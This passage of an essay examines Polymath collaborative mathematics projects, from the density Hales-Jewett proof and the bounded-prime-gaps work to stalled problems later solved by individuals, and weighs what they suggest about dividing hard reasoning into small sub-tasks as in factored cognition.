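Gowers had failed to make his strategy work alone, but that is weak evidence of what he could have done with the approach that succeeded. A fairer comparison would give him the group's total working time. About six people stayed with the proof once they had found a productive approach. If each of them worked as much as O'Donnell for all 37 days, the group spent roughly 900 to 1,100 hours, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. Gowers or Tao could plausibly have found the proof in that time, since both knew the theorem was true and the related proofs were already in print. This is a guess, as nobody ran the comparison.

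In March 2009 Nielsen reported that Tim Austin, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, had released a different proof of the theorem and had cited Polymath1 as crucial to his work. So one mathematician could absorb what the group had learned and use it to produce his own proof.

Gowers was enthusiastic about the project. *Strength in numbers* (2014) quotes him calling it "one of the most exciting six weeks of my mathematical life", and he told Rehmeyer that, compared with ordinary research, it felt like driving a car instead of pushing it. Other people's comments gave him ideas he might not otherwise have had. Somebody could often see quickly why an approach would fail, which saved him from exploring it in detail. But he also said, "I'm not sure I believe in the original idea of a super-brain", because he and other participants had in fact thought very hard. He suspected that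 part of the benefit came merely from writing his ideas down, and that even a "monomath" project, in which he wrote only to himself, might work better than ordinary private research.

Tao described Polymath to Aron as "a small-scale experiment", though he expected massive collaborations to become more common in mathematics. He thought the person in charge of such a project had to be willing to spend the time and energy to keep the discussion coherent, but did not have to be a famous mathematician. People are still starting Polymath projects, and *Polymath News and AI* (Kalai, 2026) describes plans to combine them with AI.

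Gowers's and Tao's comments suggest that the group's main advantage was speed, together with a better supply of ideas and criticism. They do not suggest that the group found a proof none of its members could understand, and both men followed the argument well enough to summarise it.

### Who contributed

Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) studied 39 contributors and 1,228 comments, and found that a small percentage of the participants wrote most of the content but almost everyone contributed something highly influential. (Counts of Polymath1's contributors and comments differ, probably because researchers chose different periods and kinds of comment.) *Using crowdsourced mathematics to understand mathematical practice* (Pease, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how they mapped which comments referred to which others and measured how central each one was. A comment counted as important if it was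 a milestone on the project's own timeline or contributed to one, if it triggered many replies, or if it usefully linked other contributions.

Gowers and Tao, and possibly a third person, emerged as leaders, who summarised progress, suggested where the discussion should go next and contributed a great deal to the proof. Some people who wrote only a few comments also had a large effect, which supports Gowers's hope that people could help without giving up weeks of their time. Contributors' seniority, estimated from their citations, did not predict how much they wrote or how important it was. However, a comment that sets off a long discussion is not necessarily one that the proof needed, and Pease and colleagues would have liked a better justification for such measures of importance.

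One unusual contributor, Dyer, could not follow all the advanced arguments, so he worked on Fujimura's problem, a puzzle about how many coins must be removed from a triangular array so that no equilateral triangle remains. This was nearly a self-contained sub-task. The puzzle did not bear on the theorem in the way he and others had suspected, but Aron still credits him with a significant contribution to the final proof.

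Gargiulo, Castaldo and colleagues (2021), in *A collaborative path to scientific discovery*, compared five Polymath projects that had led to peer-reviewed papers. In four of them, the most active 10 per cent of contributors wrote about 80 per cent of the posts, while in Polymath4 the most active 20 per cent wrote that share.

To find out who introduced new ideas, they made a dictionary of 25,035 mathematical terms and recorded which ones each post used. They then scored every post by the formula I = −ξ log ν, where ν is the post's average similarity to earlier posts, weighted toward recent ones, and ξ is its average similarity to later posts. A post scores highly if its terms differ from those in earlier posts but recur in later ones. They called the top quarter of posts innovative and compared each group's share of these with its share of all posts.

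| Project | Subject | Posts | Contributors | Group that stood out for innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath1 | Density Hales-Jewett theorem | 1,867 | 118 | Most active |
| Polymath4 | Finding prime numbers | 545 | 63 | Most active |
| Polymath5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | 2,586 | 107 | Occasional |
| Polymath8 | Bounded gaps between primes | 3,363 | 199 | Most active |
| Polymath15 | De Bruijn–Newman constant | 1,021 | 57 | Next most active |

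Gargiulo and colleagues concluded that a single post by an occasional participant can turn the work in a new direction. That is plausible, but their evidence is a pattern across groups of contributors, and the score tracks vocabulary rather than mathematical value. A post that led everyone into a failed approach would therefore score higher than a decisive step written in familiar terms. In Polymath1, the most active participants were the ones who innovated more than expected. Occasional contributors stood out only in Polymath5, whose participants did not solve their problem.

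Gargiulo and colleagues also found that on days when more people took part, each person tended to post more. In Polymath1, days with twice as many participants had about two and a half times as many posts. They attribute this to collaboration stimulating people to contribute. An exciting development could equally have drawn in more people and made everyone write more, and more posts do not always mean more progress.

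*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) compared the Polymath projects with mini-polymaths, in which Tao invited people to solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems in the same way. Dozens of people took part in each kind of project. The Olympiad problems were hard, but everyone knew that a solution was within reach, and the groups solved all of them. A few people accounted for substantially more of the activity in the research projects than in the mini-polymaths. This suggests that a crowd can share work more evenly when it knows that existing methods are enough, though there were only four mini-polymaths.

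Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether breakthroughs are recognisable when somebody posts them. They trained algorithms to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights. The algorithms beat simple baselines but did worse at this than at telling research comments from Olympiad ones, and graduate students in applied mathematics did about as well as the best algorithms. The text of a comment was a better guide to whether it was a highlight than other people's reactions to it. This is discouraging for a tree of short contributions, because somebody who receives ten answers has to notice which one matters. But the students had not taken part in the projects, and a participant who knew where the argument was stuck might have done better.

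### How much the participants could see

Everyone in Polymath1 knew the goal, could read every comment and worked on whatever they liked, none of which is true of a person in HCH. Gowers originally hoped that many people could make small contributions without much effort. Nielsen's *On scaling up the Polymath project* quotes his later view that "even to make a small contribution one must understand the big picture". Gowers was certain that this had been true of Polymath1, but not that it had to be true of every large mathematical collaboration.

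Understanding the whole project took a lot of reading. Even at 200 words a minute, which is faster than anyone reads mathematics, the 170,000 words of comments would take 14 hours, or about 85 of Ought's ten-minute turns. Boris Bukh, a Cambridge mathematician who made important early contributions, left after a few days because the project took too much time and he felt he was duplicating other people's work. Nearly all the core participants in Cranshaw and Kittur's study had started early. Dividing the project between the search for a proof and the study of low dimensions worked well, but attempts to divide either half further mostly failed, apart from a reading group that Tao set up.

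The blog format may be partly to blame. Nielsen points out that a newcomer to an open-source program can start from the current code, often from a small part of it, without reading the discussions that produced it. In Polymath1, it was hard to separate what the group knew from how it had found out. Gowers also wondered what programmers were doing that his group had not managed. Like a program, a proof consists of parts, called lemmas, which people can use without knowing how anyone proved them.

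He suggested a "proof-discovery tree", a set of web pages with the general strategy at the top, the questions it raised on pages below, their sub-questions below those, and so on until somebody had answered each one. He imagined that people might then solve a problem "without anybody taking a global view", and that a program could verify when the tree was complete. Polymath1 did not test this idea, which is very close to HCH except that visitors would choose their own pages.

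The history of Polymath1 suggests where such a tree would have trouble. If it had begun with Gowers's opening strategy, its questions would have been about triangle removal, and many of the answers might have been correct and useful. But the proof came from a different strategy, and even that one needed a second outline. Somebody near the top of the tree would have had to realise from short reports that the original questions were the wrong ones, and then think of better ones. The people who changed course in Polymath1 had been following the failed attempts in detail for weeks.

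## Bounded gaps between primes: an argument split among five groups

The participants in Polymath1 found it hard to divide their work, partly because they did not yet know what the proof would look like. Polymath8 began in June 2013 with a finished proof by Yitang Zhang, and its main aim was to lower one number in it. Its participants divided the work among five groups, which passed results from one to the next almost every day for several weeks.

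### Zhang's theorem

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. Mathematicians believe that there are infinitely many such pairs, but nobody has proved it. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and the average gap among hundred-digit numbers is about 230. Before 2013 nobody had proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than some fixed number, however large. Zhang proved it for 70,000,000. Klarreich (2013), in *Together and Alone, Closing the Prime Gap*, describes him as a lecturer at the University of New Hampshire who had once worked at a Subway restaurant to support himself.

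His proof concerns patterns called admissible tuples. The tuple (0, 2, 6) stands for the three numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6. Taking n = 5 gives 5, 7 and 11, and n = 11 gives 11, 13 and 17, all of them prime. The tuple (0, 2, 4) is ruled out because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3. A tuple is admissible if no prime rules it out in this way, which means that for every prime p, its members leave fewer than p different remainders when divided by p. The members of (0, 2, 6) leave only the remainders 0 and 2 when divided by 3, so the tuple passes for 3, and it passes for every other prime too.

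Zhang proved that if an admissible tuple has k = 3,500,000 members, then for infinitely many values of n, adding n to every member produces at least two primes. Those primes are no further apart than the tuple's first and last members. Zhang's tuple was a block of 3,500,000 consecutive primes, which spans less than 70,000,000.

To get k, Zhang adapted a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım had published in 2005, known as GPY. Give each n between x and 2x a weight w(n) that is never negative, let P(n) be the number of primes that n produces from the tuple, and add up

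S = Σ w(n) × (P(n) − 1).

If S is positive, then P(n) must be at least 2 for some n. With equal weights S is far below zero, since most values of n produce no primes at all. The weights therefore have to favour values of n whose numbers have few small divisors. Working out S for such weights requires knowing how evenly the primes are spread among the possible remainders on division by q, for many values of q at once. (For q = 10, it means that primes ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9 are about equally common.)

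A distribution estimate guarantees this evenness. The Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, an older estimate, does so on average for q up to about the square root of x, just short of what the GPY method requires. Zhang's hardest step was to get slightly past the square root, for values of q with no large prime factors. A stronger estimate allows sharper weights, which work with fewer numbers in the tuple, and a smaller tuple can span a shorter distance. Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had already shown that if the unproved Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, so that primes are evenly spread for q almost up to x, a tuple of six numbers is enough and the gap is at most 16.

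### The production line

Zhang had not tried to make his number small, and other people soon did. *The "Bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) gathers the recollections of ten people who took part or followed along. Tao recalled that ten minutes of effort offered a chance to claim the world record, however briefly. *陶哲轩：假如AI早来20年，张益唐还在刷盘子* (梦晨, 2026) reports that Tao, looking back, also said the race was pushing people to cut corners in explaining and checking their work. On 4 June he proposed turning the race into a Polymath project.

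By the middle of the month there were five groups. Zhang had derived his distribution estimate from bounds on three kinds of sums, called Types I, II and III. One group improved the bounds for Types I and II, mostly with standard methods. Another worked on Type III, where the bounds relied on deep results of Pierre Deligne. A third combined the bounds into a single distribution estimate. A fourth, the sieve group, turned that estimate into a value of k. The last group looked for the narrowest admissible tuple with k members, whose width was the new bound on the gap.

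*Bounded gaps between primes*, Polymath8's public record, shows how one improvement passed from group to group. On 19 June, k stood at about 5,450 and the gap at about 53,700, both still provisional. The next day Tao posted a better way to bound certain sums, using the fact that the relevant values of q split into small factors. It raised the limit on q from about x<sup>0.506</sup> to about x<sup>0.514</sup>. On 21 June a participant who went by v08ltu confirmed the estimate and worked out that k could be 1,470, and then 1,467. Thomas Engelsma had computed narrow tuples more than a decade earlier and had opened his database to the project, so the last step was to look up the new gap, 12,042. The bound had fallen by more than three quarters in a day, and looking up the tuple required no knowledge of the sums.

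| Date in 2013 | k | Gap | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | 3,500,000 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's proof |
| 30 May | 3,500,000 | 57,554,086 | Narrower tuples |
| 3 June | 341,640 | 4,802,222 | Less wasteful sieve argument |
| 5 June | 34,429 | 387,974 | Best weights of the GPY kind |
| 15 June | 6,329 | 60,830 | Better Type III bounds |
| 21 June | 1,467 | 12,042 | Tao's new bound on sums |
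| 27 July | 632 | 4,680 | Better Type I bounds |

Some of these values were provisional when people posted them, and the participants had to retract others that the table leaves out.

### Why the parts fitted together

Everyone was trying to lower the same number, so it was easy to tell whether a contribution helped. Andrew Sutherland, a computational number theorist at MIT who joined the tuple group, thought this kept the project moving. He also noted that the sub-problems were more or less independent, so one branch could speed up when another slowed down. Maynard, who joined later, found that he could do the work in short bursts between journeys.

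The groups also passed each other very compact results. The sieve group needed only an inequality in two parameters from the groups before it, not the pages of argument that proved it. The tuple group needed only k. By the end of June, a few lines of code could turn a new estimate into a value of k, and an online database recorded the narrowest known tuple for every k up to 5,000. In the relay, by contrast, players passed on code and notes whose meaning the next person had to reconstruct.

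Finding narrow tuples was a fully self-contained sub-task, and Sutherland described it in almost those words. Zhang's techniques lay well outside Sutherland's field, but he knew about the relevant algorithms. A program can also check whether a tuple is admissible. But this sub-task contributed the least to the final bound. With k fixed at 3,500,000, the narrower tuples of 30 May cut the gap by 18 per cent. The gap later fell by a factor of about 12,000, and nearly all of that came from reducing k, which took people who understood the analytic number theory.

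The connections between the parts also needed attention. In June, k became so small that an error term in the sieve, which had been negligible for large k, began to matter. The groups that lowered k had broken an assumption in someone else's part. Pintz, following the project from outside, found a better way to cut off the sieve, which almost eliminated the error and brought k down from around 6,000 to around 5,000. At another point, a single parameter no longer described the distribution estimate well enough, so the participants replaced it with two. Such changes are hard to make for someone who sees only one of the connected parts.

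Tao followed the whole argument. He and at least one other participant had finished reading Zhang's paper by the second week of June, and he explained most of the parts on his blog. The project's record lists his improvements to tuples, to k, and to the distribution estimates. Several other people also appear in more than one column, so the five groups were tasks with overlapping membership. Sutherland said that one reason the project succeeded was that it had a leader who could see the whole picture.

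### How much of the argument one person had to hold

When the participants combined their work, they were surprised that it filled 163 pages, about three times the length of Zhang's paper. Tao wrote that the format had split the research into manageable pieces, so nobody had to absorb the entire argument at once during the research. This is some of the best evidence for factored cognition in mathematics. Wouter Castryck, a member of the tuple group, admitted that he never understood every detail of the paper, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a co-author.

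But Emmanuel Kowalski, a number theorist at ETH Zurich, checked the whole paper line by line before the group submitted it. He recalculated every numerical constant and found one rather minor mathematical mistake. The referees found a few more slips. Kowalski thought that a similar paper without a strong leader like Tao could have serious problems if its authors wrote their sections independently and did not fully master every part. So the group did, for a time, work on an argument that probably none of its members had in mind as a whole, but its confidence in the finished paper rested partly on Kowalski's check.

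The project was certainly faster than one person would have been, and it combined knowledge that no participant had in full. Tao had little programming experience and left the heavy computing to others. Kowalski, Étienne Fouvry, Philippe Michel and Paul Nelson contributed a simpler and stronger treatment of the Type III sums, based on their own earlier work. Michel believed they would never have made this improvement public without the project and would probably have forgotten it.

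Pintz, who was working through Zhang's proof alone in the same weeks, offers a rough comparison with a single expert. On 9 June the project's record listed his provisional gap as 2,530,338, when the project's own was about 285,000. However, the project had many more working hours, so this comparison falls short of the best-member baseline. Working alone for a year or two, Tao or Pintz could plausibly have got close to 4,680, because the improvements relied mostly on known techniques. For example, when the participants worked out the best GPY-type weights, they soon learned that Pintz and two colleagues had already done so.

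None of this suggests that the group could reach an idea that no member could have reached alone with unlimited time. Zhang had the key idea before the project existed.

### Maynard's simpler route

By October 2013 the participants saw a possible way to lower the bound from 4,680 to about 4,422. Later that month James Maynard, who had just finished his doctorate at Oxford, announced a bound of 700, which he soon reduced to 600.

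Maynard had not taken part in the project. He had read several of its posts while studying Zhang's work, but did not want to compete with the project. He went back to ideas for changing the GPY sieve that he had set aside months earlier, and realised he could now overcome the obstacles. Maynard (2013), in *Small gaps between primes*, thanks Tao among others for useful conversations, and notes that he began the work while still a doctoral student.

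Maynard changed the weights. In GPY, the weight of n depends on the divisors of the product of all k numbers. Maynard's weights depend on the divisors of each number separately, through a function F(t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>k</sub>) with one variable for each member of the tuple. This gives much more freedom to favour values of n that produce several primes. The best possible F has a score, M<sub>k</sub>, which rises slowly with k. If M<sub>k</sub> is greater than 4, every admissible tuple with k members produces at least two primes infinitely often. Maynard showed that k = 105 is enough, and the narrowest admissible tuple with 105 members is 600 wide.

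The condition M<sub>k</sub> > 4 relies only on the old Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem, so Maynard did not need the distribution estimates that were the hardest part of Zhang's proof and occupied three of the project's five groups. If the Elliott–Halberstam conjecture is true, M<sub>k</sub> only has to exceed 2, and a tuple of five numbers is enough. As *Small gaps between almost-twin primes* (2024) sets out, this gives a gap of at most 12, the width of a tuple such as (0, 2, 6, 8, 12).

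Tao had begun to reach similar conclusions independently, though without Maynard's precise numbers, so at least one person in the project could have had the idea. Running the project had made Tao read and explain the GPY sieve in detail, which may well have helped him. But both men seem to have found the idea by thinking about the sieve themselves, rather than by combining other people's partial answers.

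One of the five groups was responsible for improving the sieve, so the idea fell within the project's division of labour. But that group had mostly looked for the best weights of the kind it had inherited. The bound fell almost every week, which encouraged the group to continue. The group could not tell from these gains that a different kind of weight would do far better. A tree like HCH could have gone wrong here much as it could have with Polymath1's opening strategy, by continuing to answer questions about Type III sums after the record had stopped depending on them.

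### From 600 to 246

Maynard and Tao decided to publish separately and then join the other participants in a second phase, Polymath8b. Its first plan was to combine Maynard's sieve with the project's distribution estimates. This worked for longer clusters of primes but was difficult for pairs. The estimates cover only values of q without large prime factors, and for pairs this restriction weakened the result more than the extra range improved it. The participants looked instead for better functions F.

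Much of the early progress was computational. Maynard's numbers left room for improvement, and he sent his code to Pace Nielsen, a mathematician at Brigham Young University who became one of the main contributors to this phase. The group lowered the bound on the gap from 600 to 300 by making the code more efficient and running it on more powerful computers.

The conditional bound of 12 was harder to improve. To use a tuple of four numbers, the participants needed a score above 2, but they had proved that no function F could achieve this in Maynard's original sieve. They tried modified sieves, and for weeks the score rose slowly, from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951, without reaching 2.

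The breakthrough was what they called the epsilon trick. In Maynard's sieve, F may be non-zero only where t<sub>1</sub> + … + t<sub>k</sub> is at most 1. The trick raises this limit to 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number, but the calculation can then count the primes only over a smaller region, in which the sum of the other k − 1 variables is at most 1 − ε. The wider choice of functions more than made up for the lost region. The score for four numbers rose to 2.018, and the tuple (0, 2, 6, 8) gave a gap of 8. This result also required a stronger assumption, the generalised Elliott–Halberstam conjecture.

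After more refinements, the score for three numbers also passed 2. If the conjecture holds, the tuple (0, 2, 6) then gives infinitely many pairs of primes at most 6 apart. Sieve methods alone cannot prove a smaller bound because they cannot reliably distinguish numbers with an odd number of prime factors from numbers with an even number, a limit known as the parity barrier. Pace Nielsen realised that a construction the group was trying would violate this barrier. He posted a simple comment about it, which led the experts to work out the issue formally.

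The epsilon trick is the closest Polymath8 came to a key idea of its own. Tao wrote that "we stumbled upon" it after several weeks of effort, and did not credit anyone in particular. The trick modified a sieve whose main idea came from Maynard and Tao, and the people looking for it knew that sieve thoroughly.

The trick also helped with the bound that does not depend on any conjecture. *Clusters of primes revisited* (Lewulis, 2026) reports that without it, the group's calculations gave a score of 3.986 for 53 numbers and 4.002 for 54, so 54 was the smallest tuple size they could use. With the trick they got down to 50 numbers, and the narrowest admissible tuple of that size is 246 wide. Going further seemed to require enormous computation, and the participants stopped in May 2014.

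### The bound in late 2026

The record of 246 stood for twelve years, until Julia Stadlmann, a former student of Maynard's, lowered it to 240 on 31 August 2026. According to 梦晨, she had worked alone for two years without AI tools. In *Bounded gaps between primes*, Stadlmann (2026) combined Maynard's sieve with distribution estimates like Zhang's, a combination that Polymath8b had found very difficult. She used the Bombieri–Vinogradov theorem where it applies and added a region covered by the newer estimates, whose conditions she first had to relax. This reduced k to 49. She believed the method could give a better bound with more computing power.

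AI systems soon lowered the bound further. In early September the company Axiom Math announced a bound of 212, Anthropic 188 and OpenAI 186. Weijie Su, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania and a researcher at OpenAI, had started on the problem in mid-August with an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. He told 韩扬眉 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that they reached 188 fairly smoothly, but that going from 188 to 186 took more work than anything before it. *Prime gaps at most 182* (Sharifi, 2026), dated 4 September, presents a further reduction. GPT-6 Astra wrote it at the prompting of the mathematician Romyar Sharifi. Other preprints have followed.

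These results show that the participants in Polymath8b had not exhausted the approach when they stopped. They do not show that one person could have done better than the group in 2014, since Stadlmann could draw on twelve more years of research, including her own distribution estimates. The newer work also makes the first phase look more valuable than it did after Maynard's announcement. Su explained that the proof of 186 makes fuller use of the ways q can factor, a line of research the Type I group had pursued in the summer of 2013. The proof still uses the sieve of Maynard and Tao, and Su did not think numerical refinements could get past the parity barrier.

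## Polymath projects that stalled, and who later made progress

Polymath8 began with a finished proof. Most of the other Polymath groups worked on open problems, and most of those groups did not solve them. The Polymath wiki lists 16 numbered projects, begun between 2009 and 2018.

| No. | Goal | What the group achieved | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem | A proof in six weeks | A different proof by Tim Austin, 2009 |
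| 2 | Show that every "explicitly defined" Banach space contains a classical one | Little activity | A proof for one formal meaning of "explicit", 2018 |
| 3 | Polynomial bound on the distance between corners of a polytope | Approaches, but no definite result | A slightly better bound, 2014 |
| 4 | Fast way to find large primes without randomness | Partial results | A fast method that uses randomness but nearly always returns the same prime, 2023 |
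| 5 | Erdős discrepancy problem | A reduction to a special case | Proof by Terence Tao, 2015 |
| 6 | Better bounds in Roth's theorem on evenly spaced triples | Little activity | Much better bound by Zander Kelley and Raghu Meka, 2023 |
| 7 | Hot spots conjecture for acute triangles | Partial results | Proof for all triangles by Chris Judge and Sugata Mondal, 2020 |
| 8 | Smaller gaps between primes | 4,680, then 246 | 182 or less, 2026 |
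| 9 | A route towards the P versus NP problem | Little progress | Pavel Pudlák's proof that apparently closed the route |
| 10 | Better bound for sunflowers | No better bound | Much better bound by four authors, 2019 |
| 11 | Union-closed conjecture | No proof | First constant bound, by Justin Gilmer, 2022 |
| 12 | Rota's basis conjecture | Small partial results | Half of the conjecture in 2018, nearly all of it in 2025 |
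| 13 | How often random dice beat each other in a circle | Main question settled | None needed |
| 14 | Which groups have a homogeneous length | Solved in five days | None needed |
| 15 | Lower upper bound on the de Bruijn–Newman constant | From 0.5 to 0.22 | Exactly 0, 2026 |
| 16 | Simpler proof that the plane needs at least five colours | Smaller examples | Proof that it needs at least six, 2026 |

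Ten Polymath projects (numbers 2 to 7 and 9 to 12) fell short of their main goal. On six of those problems, an individual or a team of at most four people later made a large advance.

AI has since gone further than Polymath15 and Polymath16 did on their problems. Polymath15 worked on a constant called Λ. Proving that Λ is at most 0 is equivalent to proving the Riemann hypothesis, as the polymath blog explained when the project began, and Brad Rodgers and Tao had already shown that Λ is at least 0. AI found a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, which Brumfiel (2026) covered for American public radio in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution*, so Λ is exactly 0. Polymath16 was about colouring every point of the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Aubrey de Grey had proved in 2018 that four colours are too few, and an OpenAI model has now proved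 that five are also too few, in a paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026).

By 2014, after the first nine projects, Tao had told the science writer Philip Ball, in the long version of *Strength in numbers*, that projects which seemed to need "a genuinely new idea" had not been very successful. The participants would collect the known techniques, work out why each one failed, suggest a few speculative ideas and then get stuck. Mathematicians have since made progress on three of the problems where Polymath projects stalled, using ideas simple enough to explain, so we can ask in each case whether the group could have had the idea.

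### The Erdős discrepancy problem

In the 1930s Paul Erdős asked a question about infinite sequences of +1s and −1s. He offered $500 for the answer, according to Browne's *A puzzle went unsolved for 80 years*. Erdős conjectured that in every such sequence, you can get a sum as far from zero as you like by choosing a step size d, adding up every dth term, and stopping at the right point. For example, the alternating sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … has a running total that stays at 0 or 1, but every second term is −1, so with d = 2 the sum falls without limit.

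You can keep all the sums between −1 and 1 for 11 terms, but not for 12. With a limit of 2, the participants in Polymath5 found sequences of 1,124 terms, and in 2014 Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa showed by computer that the maximum is 1,160. The long sequences were nearly multiplicative. In a multiplicative sequence f, the term in position ab is the product of the terms in positions a and b. The sum f(d) + f(2d) + … + f(nd) is then f(d) times f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n), so you only need to follow the ordinary running total.

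The group reduced the problem to one about random multiplicative sequences whose terms can be any complex numbers of size 1. It would then be enough to show that the average square of the running total grows without limit for every such sequence. Even some non-random multiplicative sequences of +1s and −1s come close to breaking the conjecture. For example, let f(n) be +1 if n leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3 and −1 if it leaves remainder 2, and let f(3n) equal f(n). The running total up to n is then the number of 1s in n written in base 3, which never exceeds 13 in the first million terms.

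The participants had stopped by the end of 2012. In January 2015 Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł announced a theorem about how multiplicative sequences behave over very short stretches. Tao worked with them to extend it and wrote about the work on his blog. That September a reader, Uwe Stroinski, suggested in a comment that the work might be related to the discrepancy problem. Tao at first thought the resemblance was superficial, but he soon had a proof.

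If the running total of a multiplicative sequence stays within 10 of zero, the sum of any block of consecutive terms is at most 20 in size, because it is the difference between two running totals. The square of that sum is then at most 400. But if nearby terms were unrelated, the squared sum of a block of 1,000 terms would average about 1,000. Nearby terms must therefore be related. Building on Matomäki and Radziwiłł's theorem, Tao proved that they can be related in this way only if the sequence closely resembles a simple pattern, such as the one based on remainders after division by 3. He ruled out those patterns with a separate argument.

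Polymath5 could not use Matomäki and Radziwiłł's theorem because it did not yet exist. The participants could perhaps have proved something similar themselves, but the result surprised experts who had spent their whole careers on multiplicative sequences. Tao's proof starts from the group's reduction, so Polymath5 also deserves part of the credit. Breakthrough Prize's *Can math be crowdsourced?* (2016) describes the project as having broken down the problem that Tao then solved.

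Stroinski's short comment mattered, and he could make it without knowing how the proof would go. But few people other than Tao, who had taken part in Polymath5, understood the new theorem and had helped to extend it, could have done much with the suggestion.

### Sunflowers

A sunflower is a collection of sets in which every pair overlaps in exactly the same elements. The sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {1, 4} form one, with 1 at the centre. So do {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, whose centre is empty. In 1960 Erdős and Richard Rado asked how many sets of size w are needed to guarantee that three of them form a sunflower. They proved that about w<sup>w</sup> are enough, according to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Begin to Tame Wild ‘Sunflower’ Problem*. For sets of 100 elements, that is 10<sup>200</sup>.

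Their argument starts by picking as many sets as possible that don't overlap. Three such sets form a sunflower. If there are at most two, every set in the family shares an element with one of them. Those two sets have at most 2w elements in total, so some element belongs to at least 1/(2w) of the sets in the family. They then keep only the sets that contain this element, remove it from each, and repeat with sets of size w − 1. There are at most w rounds, and each reduces the family by a factor of at most 2w. Erdős and Rado suspected that the true number is much smaller and grows like C<sup>w</sup> for some constant C.

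Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started Polymath10 in November 2015 to improve their bound. He proposed an approach based on algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes, and much of the discussion was about how to make it work. He titled his fourth post on the project "Back to the drawing board?" The group did not find a better bound.

In 2019 Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang reduced the bound from w<sup>w</sup> to about (log w)<sup>w</sup>. Leaving constants aside, the bound for sets of 100 elements falls from 10<sup>200</sup> to around 10<sup>66</sup>. Like Erdős and Rado, they first looked for elements that occur together in unusually many of the sets. If such elements exist, you can keep only the sets that contain them, remove the shared elements and continue with the smaller sets. The new part of the proof deals with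 spread-out families, which have no such elements.

Alweiss and his co-authors coloured every element red, blue or green at random. They showed that if the family is spread out, it very probably contains an all-red set, an all-blue set and an all-green set. These three sets cannot overlap, so they form a sunflower. To show that an all-red set exists, they revealed the red elements in stages. At each stage they could usually find a set with only about half as many elements still missing as before. About log w stages were therefore enough, which is where the logarithm in the bound comes from.

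Lovett and Zhang came to the problem from their work in theoretical computer science on simplifying logical formulas. Benjamin Rossman, another computer scientist, had introduced a random version of the sunflower in 2010, so part of the idea was in print when Polymath10 began, but in a field that Kalai's approach did not draw on. A larger or more varied group might have made the connection. But the argument by stages was new, and computer scientists who knew Rossman's work had gone nine years without finding it.

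### Union-closed sets

A family of sets is union-closed if combining any two of its sets gives a set in the family. Péter Frankl conjectured in 1979 that some element must then belong to at least half of the sets. For example, the numbers 1 to 10 have 1,024 subsets, which form a union-closed family, and each number belongs to 512 of them. Until 2022 nobody could prove the conjecture even with "half" replaced by "one millionth", because the fraction they could guarantee shrank as the family grew.

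Timothy Gowers launched Polymath11 on this problem in January 2016, and it ended a year later. Its participants explored stronger versions of the conjecture, which might have been easier to prove by induction, and looked for counterexamples to them.

Quanta Magazine's *Google Researcher, Long Out of Math, Cracks Devilish Problem About Sets* describes how Justin Gilmer made the first large advance. As a graduate student in 2013, he spent most of a year on the conjecture without making progress. He left mathematics after his doctorate and was working on machine learning at Google when he visited his old university in October 2022 and began thinking about the problem again. He worked on it in the evenings and at weekends, and in November he posted a proof that some element always belongs to at least 1 per cent of the sets.

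Gilmer used entropy, which measures how uncertain a random outcome is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss that nearly always comes up heads has much less. He considered two sets, A and B, chosen at random from a union-closed family, assuming that no element belongs to more than 1 per cent of the family's sets. If an element belongs to exactly 1 per cent of them, whether A contains it has an entropy of about 0.08 bits. The union of A and B contains that element 1.99 per cent of the time, which is less predictable, so the entropy rises to about 0.14 bits.

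Gilmer showed that something similar happens for the sets as a whole, even though learning about one element may tell you about the next. *Progress on the union-closed conjecture and offsprings in winter 2022-2023* (Cambie, 2023) reports that Gilmer proved the union has at least 1.26 times the entropy of A. But this is impossible in a union-closed family, because the union is always a member of the family, and no way of choosing a member has more entropy than choosing each with equal probability, which is how Gilmer chose A.

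The same calculation shows the method's limit. An element that belongs to a share p of the sets belongs to the union with probability 2p − p<sup>2</sup>. When p is about 0.382, this probability is 0.618, and membership in the union is as uncertain as membership in A. If p is higher, the union is more predictable than A and the argument fails. Gilmer pointed out that his method should reach 38 per cent, but he was too out of practice to do the analysis. Five days later, three groups posted proofs within hours of each other.

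Cambie gives a small example of what the method misses. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 have seven subsets with at most two elements. This family is not union-closed, because the union of {1, 2} and {3} is not in it. Each number belongs to three of the seven sets, or 43 per cent. But a set picked uniformly at random from the family has an entropy of 2.81 bits, and the union of two independent picks has only 2.70, so comparing the entropies does not reveal that the family fails to be union-closed. A refinement by other mathematicians raised the bound only to 0.38234. Frankl's full conjecture was still open in September 2026, when Angeliki Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson presented a computer-checked proof of a special case in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL* (2026).

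Unlike Tao in 2015, Gilmer did not need a new theorem. Gilmer used entropy, which Claude Shannon had introduced in 1948, and looked up the formulas in a textbook. Polymath11's participants could have used the same tools. Gilmer began with a family that had no common element and showed that taking unions must produce new sets, rather than searching a union-closed family for a common element. Cambie suggests that people may have overlooked this starting point because the conjecture already looks so simple.

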